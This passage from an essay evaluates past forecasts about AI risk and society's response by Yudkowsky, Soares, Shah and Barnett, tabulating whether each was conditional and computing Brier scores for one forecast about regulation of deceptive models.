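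The same questions apply to optimists, with two small changes. An optimist is more likely to have thought advocacy unnecessary than futile, and we look for the good outcome he forecast instead of an averted disaster.

| Forecaster | Condition stated beforehand? | Expected advocacy to fail? | Known response to this forecast? | Outcome averted, or good outcome achieved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2017 | No; he allowed only that surprises might help | Mostly; he couldn't see how it would succeed | None | No; action is still inadequate by his standard |
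| Soares, 2022 | Partly; he argued from a campaign that had failed | Yes | None; it gave donors a reason to stop | No; he still saw no serious response in 2025 |
| Shah, 2019 | Yes; no further intervention by longtermists | No; he thought AI probably safe without it | None | Too early; he was forecasting survival |
| Barnett, 2023 | Yes; he expected rules with or without a campaign | No; he thought it unnecessary for getting rules | None | Too early; one forecast runs until 2035 |

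Yudkowsky's main forecast was that action on AI risk would be inadequate, and he doesn't need to defend it by saying that his essay changed the outcome. If he meant that people would do nothing at all until the end, he was probably wrong about 2023. He can't blame that error on the essay's influence, because he didn't make his forecast conditional on the essay being ignored, and nobody has shown that an official acted on it.

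Soares fails the second test most clearly, since he doubted that advisers would achieve much. His 2025 forecast with Yudkowsky, that a small disaster would help only if officials had prepared to use it, does better because others can check that condition next time.

Shah was the most careful about his condition, though people who quoted him often dropped it. According to AI Impacts, his 90% was also a guess made before he took other researchers' opinions into account, so it shouldn't be compared with someone else's final view. It applied only if longtermists did no further work, and they did much more after 2019. If AI never kills everyone, Shah will deserve a good score for whatever chance he gave survival in a world where they kept working, which was presumably higher than the 90% people quote.

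Barnett published *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened and two days after Biden signed the executive order. He had already seen much of the 2023 response, so he can't be credited with predicting it. He also gave a 60–90% chance of American rules on deceptive models by 2035, which is a real forecast, but the wide range makes it hard to score. If the rules arrive by then, his Brier score (lower is better) will be 0.16 using the 60% figure or 0.01 using the 90% figure. If they don't, it will be 0.36 or 0.81. Even a good score wouldn't test his claim that governments would regulate without a campaign, unless the people worried about AI stopped campaigning first.
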